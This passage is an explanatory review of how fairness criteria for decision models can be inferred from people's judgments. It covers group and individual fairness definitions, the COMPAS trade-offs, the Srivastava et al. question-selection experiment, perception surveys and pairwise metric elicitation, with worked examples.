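# Learning a Fairness Criterion from People's Judgments of Model Decisions

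## What it means to infer a fairness criterion

Statistical models help banks decide who gets a loan and help courts decide who goes free before trial. A fairness criterion is a rule for judging whether such a model treats people fairly. Researchers have written down dozens of these rules, mostly as equations, and a model that passes one often fails another. A developer can pick a criterion by arguing from ethics or law. The developer can also show people decisions or models, record what they choose, rate, compare or correct, and infer the criterion that best accounts for their answers. The people who answer are called stakeholders, meaning anyone with a claim to be heard on the system, including the people it decides about, the people who use it, domain experts and the general public.

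### The definitions and their conflicts

Most fairness criteria in use compare how a model treats two or more groups. A group fairness metric is a number that measures this, such as the gap between the groups' approval rates. Demographic parity requires that gap to be zero. If Ŷ = 1 stands for approval and A for a person's group, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). This condition does not depend on whether the applicants are qualified, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to it for that reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A bank could approve qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, and still meet the condition if it approved the same percentage of each group. And if the groups repay at different rates, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would fail to meet it.

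Their own proposal uses the true outcome, Y. "Equalized odds" requires the approval rate to match across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would not. "Equal opportunity", a weaker version, requires this only among people who would repay, so that these applicants run the same risk of a wrongful refusal, or false negative, in each group. Both are forms of error-rate parity, the requirement that groups suffer a given kind of error at the same rate. In bail decisions, the "positive" prediction is that the defendant will reoffend, so keeping a harmless person in jail is a false positive. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, raises the deeper worry that error rates use the recorded outcome as a stand-in for merit, so equalizing them does no good where past injustice shaped the record.

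The conflict between criteria became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica obtained records from Broward County, Florida, and found that among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants had received higher scores than white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both races. Both claims were accurate. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people who turn out positive. The first condition is calibration, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 turn out positive. The second is that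 people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who don't turn out positive also have the same average score in each group. Approximate versions of these conditions conflict as well. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) contains a similar result for yes-or-no predictions.

A small calculation shows how fairness criteria can conflict. Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, so that error rates are equal. Half of group A would repay, but only a fifth of group B would. The model then approves 50% of A and 32% of B, so demographic parity fails. Of the people it approves, 80% repay in A and only 50% in B, so an approval predicts repayment much less well in B. Somebody therefore has to choose which equality to give up. *What Should We Do when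 Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a review by a co-author of the 2016 theorem, stresses that the problem is mathematical and applies to human judges as much as to algorithms.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines fairness for individuals instead of groups. Individual fairness requires a model to treat people similarly when they are similar in ways relevant to the task. The formal version needs a similarity metric d(x, y), which measures how far apart two people are for the task. If M(x) is the model's distribution over outcomes for person x, and D measures the distance between two distributions, the condition is D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people. With a yes-or-no decision and the simplest choice of D, two applicants at distance 0.1 may differ in their chance of approval by at most ten percentage points.

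What the criterion requires then depends on the metric d. If two applicants have equal incomes and debts, but one spent a year out of work to nurse a parent, the inequality doesn't determine whether that year makes them different. Dwork and colleagues called justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagined that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organization propose one, and they asked how many questions to an expert panel it would take to approximate the right one. Later researchers have tried to learn it from people's answers. The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment doesn't settle the choice of metric either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry shows that both parties to the COMPAS dispute could appeal to this maxim, since "like" can mean the same future conduct or the same score.

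### From answers to a criterion

Every attempt to infer a criterion has five parts, and most disputes about a result turn out to be disputes about one of them.

The candidate set holds the criteria that the method can return, and the method cannot infer any other criterion, however many people answer. The set may be a short list of group metrics, every possible weighting of two or three metrics, or a family of distance functions. Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, left it almost unrestricted by defining a person's criterion as whatever set of demands the person makes about pairs of individuals.

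The next step is to ask people a question. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, sort earlier work by what researchers showed people: single decisions to judge or relabel, models to choose between, or the metrics themselves with an explanation. A common format is the pairwise comparison, in which people see two items and say which is fairer, more deserving or preferable. What respondents see matters as much as how the question is worded, because if they cannot see who was qualified, their answers cannot reflect a concern for error rates.

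People slip, tire and waver between close options, so a method that took each answer as certain could throw out the right criterion at the first slip. The response model deals with this by assigning a probability to each answer, given the criterion a person holds. Let u(i) be how well item i does under that criterion, for instance minus the gap between groups. The logistic model is

P(choose i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(i) − u(j)])),

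where β sets how sharply people respond to differences. At β = 0 they flip coins, and at a very large β they almost never err. The Bradley-Terry model has the same curve, but usually fits a separate strength to each item directly. The probit model replaces the curve with the normal distribution's, Φ([u(i) − u(j)]/σ), as if people saw the difference through normally distributed noise of size σ. The two curves nearly coincide in the middle and part company at the extremes, where a single perverse answer counts for more under the probit. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, used a softmax over two disparity scores, which for two options is a logistic in their difference. They called it one reasonable choice among numerous alternatives, and that is about as much support as most response models get.

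An estimator infers the criterion from people's answers. It may find the criterion that makes those answers most probable, or start with prior probabilities and update them with Bayes' rule. An auditor can then check an existing model against the inferred criterion, a buyer can rank several models by it, and a developer can train a new model with it as a constraint. Errors in the criterion are more serious with each of these uses. A slightly wrong criterion can lead an auditor to raise a false alarm, but a developer who trains on it builds the error into every decision the new model makes.

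### An example with four models

Take two groups, A and B, of ten applicants each, with five qualified people in each group. Four models select as follows.

| Model | Selected from A | Selected from B | Gap in selection rates | Gap in false-negative rates | Errors in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (5 qualified) | 3 (3 qualified) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 (4 qualified) | 5 (4 qualified) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
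| 3 | 5 (5 qualified) | 5 (3 qualified) | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 (4 qualified) | 4 (4 qualified) | 0.2 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose the only candidate criteria are demographic parity and equal false-negative rates, each with a prior probability of 50%, and responses follow the logistic model with β = 5. A respondent sees Models 1 and 2 and calls Model 2 fairer. Someone who holds demographic parity would give that answer with probability 0.82, and someone who holds equal false-negative rates would give it with probability 0.88. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the respondent holds equal false-negative rates rises from 50% to 52%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing about which criterion the respondent holds.

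Asking a thousand more people about the same pair would help only if the researcher already knew β and could therefore interpret the difference between 82% and 88%. With β at 6.7, holders of demographic parity would also pick Model 2 88% of the time. When β is unknown, the criterion is not identifiable from this pair, meaning that even an unlimited number of answers could not single it out. A choice of Model 1 is no easier to interpret, because Model 1 makes fewer errors and the respondent may simply care about accuracy.

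Asking people to choose between Models 3 and 4 is more informative. Both models make four errors, so total accuracy doesn't affect the choice, and the two criteria now favor different models. The probability of choosing Model 4 is 0.88 under equal false-negative rates and 0.27 under demographic parity, so that choice raises the probability of equal false-negative rates from 50% to 77%. Choosing Model 3 would instead raise the probability of demographic parity to 86%. Three independent choices on pairs like this one, all favoring equal false-negative rates, would raise the probability of that criterion to 97%.

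The same pair also helps identify the criterion of a person who cares about both gaps. Suppose the person puts weight w on the selection gap and 1 − w on the false-negative gap, and prefers the model with the smaller weighted sum. That sum is 0.4(1 − w) for Model 3 and 0.2w for Model 4. If the person doesn't slip, choosing Model 3 means w is above two thirds, and choosing Model 4 means it is below. Choices between pairs with other gaps narrow the range.

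Even so, the 97% assumes that the person uses one of the two candidate criteria. Someone who wants equal accuracy would also choose Model 4, because it has the smaller gap in overall error rates (three errors in A against one in B, where Model 3 has none against four). A longer list that included equal accuracy would have exposed this ambiguity. Leaving it out is a mild case of misspecification, a mismatch between how people really judge and what the candidate set or response model assumes. A sensible lender would also not face this choice, since Model 2 closes both gaps and makes four errors in total, as Models 3 and 4 do. The pair is useful for diagnosis, but respondents may well find it odd.

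### Describing what people think fair, and showing that it is fair

If the inference went perfectly and showed that nearly everyone holds demographic parity as their fairness criterion, that would be a fact about people. Srivastava and colleagues distinguish descriptive ethics, which studies people's attitudes toward morality, from normative ethics, which creates or evaluates standards for what people should do. They classify their own experiment, which matched participants to one of four definitions of fairness, as descriptive. But they also argue that the most appropriate notion of fairness is the one that reflects people's idea of it in the given context, which is a normative claim.

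*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to this kind of step in general, because no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values would close the gap, but the paper rejects that premise because people regularly behave in ways no machine should copy, such as cheating a little. The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a survey can prove a criterion right. It does not rule out the more modest premise that people who live under a decision system are owed a say in its rules. That premise gives their answers weight without making them correct. It also makes it matter who answers, since defendants have a much clearer claim to a say in a bail model than paid survey-takers do.

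One reason to ask people for their judgments is that otherwise developers decide according to their own preferences, and Jung and colleagues doubt that researchers alone should define fairness. They add that people often cannot state their conception of fairness but can recognize a fair or unfair outcome in a specific case. Luo and colleagues cite evidence that stakeholders' notions of fairness often differ from what experts measure in practice. *Descriptive AI Ethics* (2021), which is about who bears responsibility for harm by autonomous systems, recommends a mixed approach in which public opinion informs the normative debate without replacing it. This seems the most defensible position for fairness criteria as well.

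*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) makes the most developed case against this. It studies San Francisco's public schools, where from 2011 families ranked the schools they wanted and an algorithm followed the rankings as far as places allowed. By 2018 the school board had voted to redesign the system, in part because it had failed to produce diverse classrooms. Parents had to choose among 72 elementary schools and relied heavily on other parents for advice. White, well-off parents described a strong preference among their peers for a few "best" schools. Families without a car could not use distant schools that had no bus route. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programs in poor neighborhoods, but families could not express that by ranking existing schools. The schools would still have been heavily segregated if every child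 had received their first choice.

Not all of this critique applies here. Parents were ranking schools for their own children, whereas people asked which model is fairer are making a judgment about strangers, so self-interest should distort it less. But the objection to the limited set of options applies fully. A respondent who thinks no algorithm should set bail cannot express that by choosing between Model 3 and Model 4, and the estimator will count the answer as support for one parity or the other. Robertson and Salehi would keep preference-gathering, which they think is useful where participants have roughly equal power, but they want to add more ways to answer, including public deliberation over what the options should be.

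People also disagree, so a single inferred criterion usually comes from combining several people's criteria. *EARN Fairness* (2024) cites findings that data scientists prefer group metrics in lending while domain experts look mainly to individual fairness, and that people of the same stakeholder type split between equalized odds and demographic parity in child-maltreatment screening. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) repeats a concern that minority opinions can vanish inside a stakeholder group. The method of combining criteria can decide the outcome. Suppose 60 people care only about the selection gap (w = 1) and 40 care only about the false-negative gap (w = 0). In a vote, Model 3 beats Model 4 by 60 to 40. If the weights are averaged instead, w is 0.6, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so Model 4 wins. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) compares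 averaging preferences with voting on outcomes and finds that averaging makes results unstable and rewards people who misstate their views. It calls for deliberation that gives disadvantaged communities an effective voice.

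## Matching people to one of four fairness definitions

Srivastava and colleagues made the same kind of inference as in the four-model example, but with four candidate criteria instead of two and real people's answers instead of invented ones. They studied two settings, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer, and concluded that demographic parity, the simplest of the four criteria, best captures what people think is fair. Before the experiment, they had registered different hypotheses, that most people would care about false negatives or false positives in crime prediction and about equal accuracy in medicine.

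### What participants saw

The researchers recruited 100 people per setting on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them five dollars each. Each question showed ten hypothetical people with their race, gender and true outcome, such as whether a defendant reoffended, along with two algorithms' predictions for each person. The participant picked the more discriminatory algorithm and typed a reason. The predictions changed between questions, but the ten people were always three white men, two white women, two Black men and three Black women, according to Dasch, Rice and colleagues in *Opportunities for a More Interdisciplinary Approach*. Both algorithms in a question made the same number of errors, so participants could not choose based on overall accuracy.

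The four candidate criteria were demographic parity, false negative parity, error parity and false discovery parity. False negative parity requires equal false-negative rates across groups. In the crime setting, a false negative is a person who reoffended although the algorithm predicted they would not. Error parity requires the same share of wrong predictions in each group. False discovery parity requires that, among the people the algorithm labeled likely to reoffend, the same share of labels be wrong in each group.

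### Twenty questions out of 9,262

The researchers had 9,262 possible questions, and they asked each participant at most 20 because the task is slow and soon becomes repetitive. To decide which 20, they first needed a response model. For each algorithm and each criterion, they took the relevant rate in every group and boiled the rates down to one inequality score, the generalized entropy index:

E = (1/2N) Σ [(b_G/μ)² − 1]

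Here b_G is the rate for group G, μ is the average of the groups' rates, and N is the number of groups. Equal rates give a score of 0. Rates of 0.8 and 0.2 in two groups give (1.56 − 0.84)/4 = 0.18. The two algorithms' scores then go into the logistic response model with no scaling factor, so β is 1. If Algorithm 1 scores 0.18 and Algorithm 2 scores 0, the probability that a person names Algorithm 1 as more discriminatory is 1/(1 + e^(−0.18)) = 0.545.

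This makes the respondent's answers very noisy. Someone who cares only about demographic parity, comparing an algorithm that flags 80% of one group and 20% of the other with one that flags both groups equally, would still call the second more discriminatory 45% of the time. The answers are less noisy when the disparity is larger. With the index computed over the four combinations of race and gender, an algorithm that flags only Black women scores 1.5, and the respondent would correctly call it more discriminatory than an even-handed one 82% of the time.

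Each of the four criteria starts with a probability of 25%. Suppose the algorithms score 0.18 and 0 on demographic parity and tie on the other three criteria, and the participant names Algorithm 1. People who hold demographic parity would give that answer with probability 0.545, and everyone else with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability of demographic parity rises to 0.545/(0.545 + 3 × 0.5), or 26.6%. Twenty such answers would raise it to only 65%.

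A question is more informative when the criteria disagree on it. Suppose Algorithm 2 scores 0.18 on the other three criteria and Algorithm 1 scores 0. People who hold those criteria would name Algorithm 1 with probability 0.455, so the same answer raises the probability that the person holds demographic parity to 28.5%, and twenty such answers in a row would raise it to 92%.

The researchers found such questions with an algorithm called EC² (Equivalence Class Edge Cutting). In principle it works like this:

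1. List every possible full set of answers to the 9,262 questions, and file each set under the criterion that best explains it.
2. Draw a line between every two sets filed under different criteria.
3. Ask the question whose answer should eliminate the most lines, weighted by probability.
4. Strike out the sets that the answer contradicts, along with their lines, and repeat until no lines remain. Every surviving set then points to the same criterion.

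There are 2^9262 such sets, far too many to list, so Srivastava and colleagues used an approximation that works directly with the probabilities of the four criteria. It gives each unused question t a score:

Δ(t) = Σ_o P(o) Σ_i P(h_i | o)² − Σ_i P(h_i)²

In this formula, o is one of the two possible answers, h_i is one of the four criteria, and all probabilities account for earlier answers. The sum of squared probabilities is 0.25 when the four criteria are equally likely and 1 when one is certain, so Δ measures how much closer to certainty the researcher is expected to get by asking the question. Δ is about 0.0004 for the first question above, where three criteria favor neither answer, and 0.0015 for the second, where three criteria favor one answer and demographic parity favors the other. It would be 0.0020 if two criteria favored one answer and two favored the other, all by the same margin.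 After a random first question, the program asks the highest-scoring question, updates the four probabilities and scores the remaining questions again.

Most of the 9,262 questions resemble the first kind more than the last, or distinguish between criteria that earlier answers have already made improbable, so asking questions at random is inefficient. The researchers simulated a participant for each criterion and needed at least 600 answers to random questions to assign that criterion a high probability, compared with about 20 when they chose the questions. But the simulated participants answered exactly as the response model assumes. The reduction applies to real people only to the extent that they do too, and if they don't, choosing questions with the wrong model can compound the error.

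### What the answers matched

The researchers counted a participant as matched if one criterion ended with a probability above 80%. They later repeated the experiment, replacing demographic parity with false positive parity and false omission parity. False omission parity requires the same share of "low-risk" labels to be wrong in each group. Fifty people judged each setting in that second run.

| Criterion | Crime | Skin cancer | Crime, second run | Skin cancer, second run |
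|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% | removed | removed |
| Error parity | 0% | 3% | 0% | 28% |
| False discovery parity | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| False negative parity | 4% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| False positive parity | not offered | not offered | 32% | 18% |
| False omission parity | not offered | not offered | 0% | 0% |
| No match | 14% | 24% | 50% | 52% |

In the first run, demographic parity won by a huge margin, and careless answers are an unlikely explanation. When the researchers simulated people who answered at random, demographic parity came out ahead far less often. They also admitted only workers with a 99% approval rate and required a reason for every choice. Because the response model assumes so much noise, a participant had to be fairly consistent to pass 80%. So most participants answered much as a believer in demographic parity would, though it is harder to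 say whether they believe in it.

### Did participants mean demographic parity?

Demographic parity is by far the easiest of the four to see in the display, because a participant only has to count how many people of each color the algorithm flagged. To check false negative parity, the participant has to find the people in each group who reoffended, count how many of them the algorithm missed, and compare the shares between groups. A typical explanation from someone matched to demographic parity was that the algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", which ignores the true outcomes.

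Srivastava and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested a second interface on 20 people per setting. It showed the disparities on all four criteria in a drop-down menu, so participants didn't have to calculate them. In the crime setting, 17 of the 20 still matched demographic parity, but only nine did in the cancer setting. The researchers describe this as a majority in both settings, but nine out of 20 is less than half, and a drop from 73% to 45% would be unlikely to occur by chance even in so small a group. The test is therefore good evidence against the objection in the crime setting but weak evidence in the cancer setting.

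The researchers also repeated the matching without demographic parity. About half of the participants then matched none of the remaining definitions, which the researchers take as support for their original finding. But if 80% of people really hold demographic parity in the crime setting, at most 20% could hold one of the other definitions. The second run confidently assigned one to 50%, so at least 30% of participants were matched to a definition they do not hold. A probability above 80% means only that one candidate explains a person's answers much better than the other candidates do. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed at least one of their candidates represents human judgment well.

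Both lists omit a plausible criterion, that an algorithm should ignore race and gender. This criterion is procedural, meaning that it concerns how a decision is made rather than who gets what. The display contained no criminal records or medical histories, so race and gender were the only characteristics that could explain a difference in treatment. A participant who thinks algorithms should ignore race, and who sees an algorithm flag more Black people than white people, may well conclude that it used race. EC² would match that participant to demographic parity. But an algorithm that ignores race can violate demographic parity, because it will still flag groups at different rates if they differ in the features it uses.

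Other experiments suggest that many people do favor this kind of blindness. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) tested several fairness criteria for hiring algorithms. Participants rated an algorithm as fairer than one with no stated criterion only when it was explicitly blind to demographic characteristics. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran two experiments, on hiring and bail, with 1,193 people in total. People of all political leanings approved of algorithms that treated everyone equally regardless of group, and condemned algorithms that favored historically privileged groups. They disagreed about algorithms that favored historically marginalized groups. In hiring, liberals rated these as highly as the group-blind algorithms, while conservatives rated them as badly as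 those that favored privileged groups. In bail decisions, the disagreement was between racial minorities and the majority.

Of Srivastava's participants, 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of the US population. The researchers found no significant difference between liberals and conservatives, with 80% and 74% matching demographic parity in the crime setting. But there were only about 19 conservatives, so that gap amounts to roughly one person, and the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. It is also possible that liberals and conservatives agree when they see an algorithm treat groups differently for no visible reason, and disagree only when equal outcomes would require favoring one group, a situation none of the 20 questions covered.

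Nor could anyone give up some equality for better predictions, since the two algorithms were always equally accurate. The researchers put that choice to people in a separate survey with three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

More people chose accuracy over equality when the stakes were high (skin cancer or jail time) than when they were lower (flu symptoms or bail). This was consistent with the researchers' third hypothesis, but the options were a poor test of how much people value equality. The perfectly equal algorithm is worse for women than the most accurate one, so choosing it means making everyone worse off.

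In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in a survey of 777 Americans. Between 68% and 80% of participants, depending on the setting, chose an accurate but biased system over a fairer, less accurate one. However, the biased system in the example favored brunettes, and people might be less tolerant of one that favored a race.

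### Understanding a criterion and agreeing with it

People's answers can't reveal support for the more complicated criteria if they don't understand them. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) tested people's understanding in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*. They explained a hiring rule in plain words and asked nine questions about it, such as whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. In a first survey, 147 people read a rule based on demographic parity and answered an average of 6.2 questions correctly. In a second, 349 people each read one of four rules: demographic parity, equalized odds, or one of two versions of equal opportunity, based on false negatives and false positives. After adjusting for education, people who read the false negative rule scored 11 percentage points lower than people who read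 the demographic parity rule. Several wrote that they did not understand why qualified candidates would not get an offer.

This supports the suspicion that false negative parity was at a disadvantage in Srivastava's experiment. Saha's other main finding is less favorable to demographic parity. In the first survey, people who disagreed with the demographic parity rule had understood it better, averaging 7.0 correct answers against 5.5 among those who agreed. The second survey showed the same tendency across all four rules, but very weakly. The correlation between a person's comprehension score and liking the rule was −0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation.

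Dasch and colleagues, who are psychologists and machine learning researchers, criticize the scoring in the second survey. Its reliability for the individual rules ranged from 0.39 to 0.64, below the usual threshold of 0.70. Saha's team then dropped the questions that fitted badly, which left only four for the false negative rule. The first survey reached the threshold and covered only demographic parity, so it deserves more weight here. It doesn't show that understanding the rule makes people reject it, since education or an interest in the subject could affect both. Still, if most people favored demographic parity on reflection, we would not expect those who understood it best to be the most likely to object.

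### Surveys that asked in other ways

People also seem to move away from equal treatment of groups or individuals when they have a reason to distinguish between them. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked 200 people how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. Participants rated the fairness of three decisions: giving everything to the better applicant, splitting the money equally, or splitting it in proportion to the repayment rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split is about $31,800 to $18,200. Participants rated the proportional split fairer than the equal split at every pair of rates tested, even 55% and 50%. They also rated it fairer than giving everything to the better applicant, except when the gap in rates was very large.

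In a second study, 1,800 people also learned the applicants' race, and the proportional split was again rated fairest overall. Race affected how participants rated the other two decisions. When the gap in repayment rates was large, they thought it fairer to give everything to the applicant with the higher rate than to split equally, but only if that applicant was Black. Saxena's team read this as some support for affirmative action.

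These results don't directly contradict Srivastava's, because dividing money between two people doesn't test parity between groups. The proportional split also always lies between the other two options, so people who like a compromise would choose it whatever they think about merit. But participants used the repayment rates once they had them, and demographic parity does not depend on those rates.

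In a closer comparison, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) had 109 science and engineering students in Zurich judge an algorithm that assigned places in a job coaching program. The students saw how many Black and white job seekers the algorithm had classified correctly and incorrectly, then chose the most appropriate of four neutrally labeled metrics. Only 22 (20%) chose demographic parity, while 48 chose equal opportunity, the most common choice. Half of the students first had to think about who benefits from coaching and who deserves it. This noticeably shifted their choices, so even a considered choice of metric depends on how people are prepared to make it. In *I think this is fair* (2025), people could choose among eight metrics or write their own. Individual fairness metrics were popular, as was a version of demographic parity that compares only people who are alike in some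 relevant respect.

Wording can also influence people's answers. In a 2020 bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues with 502 participants, a slim majority preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. Dasch and colleagues point out that the charts labeled the first "Mistakenly Denied Bail" and the second "Accuracy". The first label describes a vivid loss rather than an abstract virtue, and people tend to give losses more weight. Srivastava asked which algorithm was more "discriminatory", which may have had a similar effect because the word prompts people to look for differences between groups. Asking which algorithm was fairer might have drawn more attention to errors.

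In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied what people knew about the reasons for a disparity. Their 85 participants, most of whom had some technical background, rated models that predict cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred a final model with equal accuracy when they didn't know how accurate a separate model for each group could be, or knew that the separate models were equally accurate. When they knew that the separate models reached, for example, 88% for one group and 78% for the other, they tended to rate a final model that kept this gap as the fairest. They clearly preferred it to a model with 83% for both groups. They preferred it less clearly to a model with 88% for both, even though that model would have helped one group and harmed nobody. Tong's team suggests that people may have treated the first figures they saw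 as a baseline. The preference for keeping the gap was no longer statistically significant if the better-served group also had three or 20 times more training data. People who judge this way have a fairness criterion that depends on why the groups differ, and Srivastava's display didn't include that information.

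## Recovering weights by asking people to compare classifiers

Srivastava's experiment could return only one of four labels, and it didn't let participants accept more mistakes in exchange for more equality. Metric elicitation, which Hiranandani, Koyejo and colleagues have developed since 2018, removes both limits. A person compares pairs of classifiers (models that sort people into categories, such as "approve" and "refuse") by their error rates. An algorithm uses these choices to work out a cost function, which describes how heavily the person weighs each kind of error, each gap between groups, and equality against accuracy. The candidate set contains every possible combination of these weights.

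### Two kinds of error

The basic version ignores groups. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, use the example of a doctor choosing between models that flag patients for cancer. A model can be right by flagging a patient who has cancer (a true positive) or by clearing one who doesn't (a true negative). Let TP and TN be the shares of all patients in these two groups. The share of patients with cancer is fixed, so TP and TN also determine the number of missed cancers and false alarms. If the doctor's preferences are linear, each model gets a score:

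score = m₁ × TP + m₀ × TN

Multiplying both weights by ten would change every score but not which model scores higher, so we can learn only the ratio of the weights from comparisons. If we draw the weights as an arrow, only its direction matters, and we can describe that direction with a single angle θ, where m₁ = cos θ and m₀ = sin θ. As long as the doctor likes both kinds of correct answer, θ lies between 0° and 90°.

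Each ratio of weights has its own best classifier. Suppose the doctor puts weight m₁ on true positives and m₀ on true negatives, and a patient has cancer with probability p. Flagging the patient scores m₁p on average and clearing the patient scores m₀(1 − p), so the doctor should want a flag whenever p is at least m₀/(m₀ + m₁). With weights of 0.875 on true positives and 0.125 on true negatives, that threshold is 12.5%. Finding the doctor's favorite threshold is therefore the same as finding the weights.

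At θ = 0° the best classifier flags everyone, and at 90° it flags no one. Between these extremes, the doctor's score rises to a single peak and then falls, which makes binary search possible. The algorithm takes five evenly spaced angles and builds the best classifier for each, and the doctor compares each neighboring pair. The four answers show which half of the range contains the peak, and the algorithm repeats the search within that half. Five rounds, or 20 comparisons, narrow the range from 90° to less than 3°. Making the answer ten times more precise takes three or four more rounds. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this logarithmic growth in the number of comparisons. They also extend the search to ratios of linear scores, which include common measures such as the F1 score.

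In practice, a limited dataset makes the search less precise because the achievable error rates change in steps instead of along a smooth curve. The researchers simulated 28 sets of weights on two real datasets. With a tolerance of about 1°, the search failed more than half the time on both. With a tolerance of about 6°, it failed 0% to 7% of the time on the dataset with 19,020 records and 7% to 43% of the time on the one with 569, depending on how they fitted the underlying model.

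### Adding the gaps between groups

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, add fairness to the cost function:

cost = (1 − λ) × Σ aᵢrᵢ + λ × Σ bᵢ|rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B)|

Here rᵢ is the overall rate of error type i, and rᵢ(A) and rᵢ(B) are the rates in groups A and B. The weights aᵢ represent how bad each error is, the weights bᵢ represent how bad each gap is, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of gaps relative to errors. The squared weights in each set sum to 1. With more than two groups, every pair of groups has its own gap weights.

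This family includes equal opportunity and weighted versions of equalized odds, but not demographic parity, because the gap in approval rates also depends on how many people in each group are qualified. So the method could not return demographic parity, the criterion that most of Srivastava's participants matched.

To see how the search works, imagine a loan officer whose weights the algorithm doesn't know. The officer puts a weight of 0.6 on wrongful refusals (false negatives) and 0.8 on approving people who default (false positives). Among the gaps between groups, the officer cares only about the one in wrongful refusals, and λ is 0.4. Groups A and B contain equal numbers of people who would repay and equal numbers who would default.

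**Error weights.** The algorithm first asks about classifiers that have the same error rates in both groups. This makes all gaps zero and the cost linear, so the angle search works as before. The officer treats four extra points of wrongful refusals as equal to three extra points of bad approvals, and the search recovers that ratio.

**Gap weights.** The absolute value in the formula makes these weights harder to recover. Another wrongful refusal in group A widens the gap if A already has more of them than B, and narrows it if A has fewer. The cost therefore bends where the groups are equal, and a search for a single direction could fail if its questions fell on both sides of the bend.

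The solution is to give group B an extreme classifier, so that the algorithm knows in advance which group has the higher rate of each error. If everyone in B gets a loan, B has no wrongful refusals and a 100% rate of bad approvals. Whatever happens in A, its rate of wrongful refusals cannot be lower than B's and its rate of bad approvals cannot be higher. The cost is then linear in A's two error rates, with these weights:

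- wrongful refusals in A: (1 − λ) × 0.6/2 + λb₁
- bad approvals in A: (1 − λ) × 0.8/2 − λb₂

The angle search finds the ratio between them, which is 0.58 to 0.24 for this officer. The algorithm then repeats the search with a classifier that refuses everyone in B. This reverses the signs in front of b₁ and b₂, and the ratio becomes −0.22 to 0.24. The error weights are already known, so the algorithm can work out from the two ratios that b₁ is 1 and b₂ is 0.

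The −0.22 means that when every applicant in B is refused, this officer would rather have more of the qualified applicants in A refused too, because that narrows the gap. The formula implies this unpleasant preference, but a real loan officer who cares about equality might well answer differently.

**The trade-off.** Once the algorithm knows both sets of weights, it can reduce any classifier to an error cost and a gap cost. Consider these two:

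| Classifier | Wrongful refusals, A | Wrongful refusals, B | Bad approvals, both groups | Error cost | Gap cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 29% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 15% | 0.27 | 0 |

Classifier 1 has a total cost of 0.20(1 − λ) + 0.18λ, and Classifier 2 has a total cost of 0.27(1 − λ). They tie at λ = 0.28. The officer prefers Classifier 2, so λ is above 0.28.

λ is now known to lie between 0.28 and 1, so the next pair should tie at the midpoint, 0.64. In one such pair, Classifier 3 has an error cost of 0.20 and a gap cost of 0.09, while Classifier 4 has an error cost of 0.36 and a gap cost of 0. The officer prefers Classifier 3 because removing a small gap isn't worth so many extra errors. λ must therefore lie between 0.28 and 0.64, and three more questions of this kind would narrow the range to less than 0.05.

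The published algorithm searches for λ less directly, using four comparisons for each halving. Its questions are also stranger than these, because they use error rates close to those of a coin flip. Any group can have a coin flip's rates, so staying close to them ensures that some classifier could achieve the rates in a question for every group. In the simulations, the rates it varied stayed within a distance of 0.2 of a coin flip's. In the search for λ, one group's classifier is no better than a coin flip, and every other group's classifier is exactly as good as one. The weights found this way also apply to good classifiers if the person's cost function has the assumed form. Otherwise, a loan officer's opinions about useless classifiers may not reliably predict how the officer would choose between useful ones.

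### The number of questions

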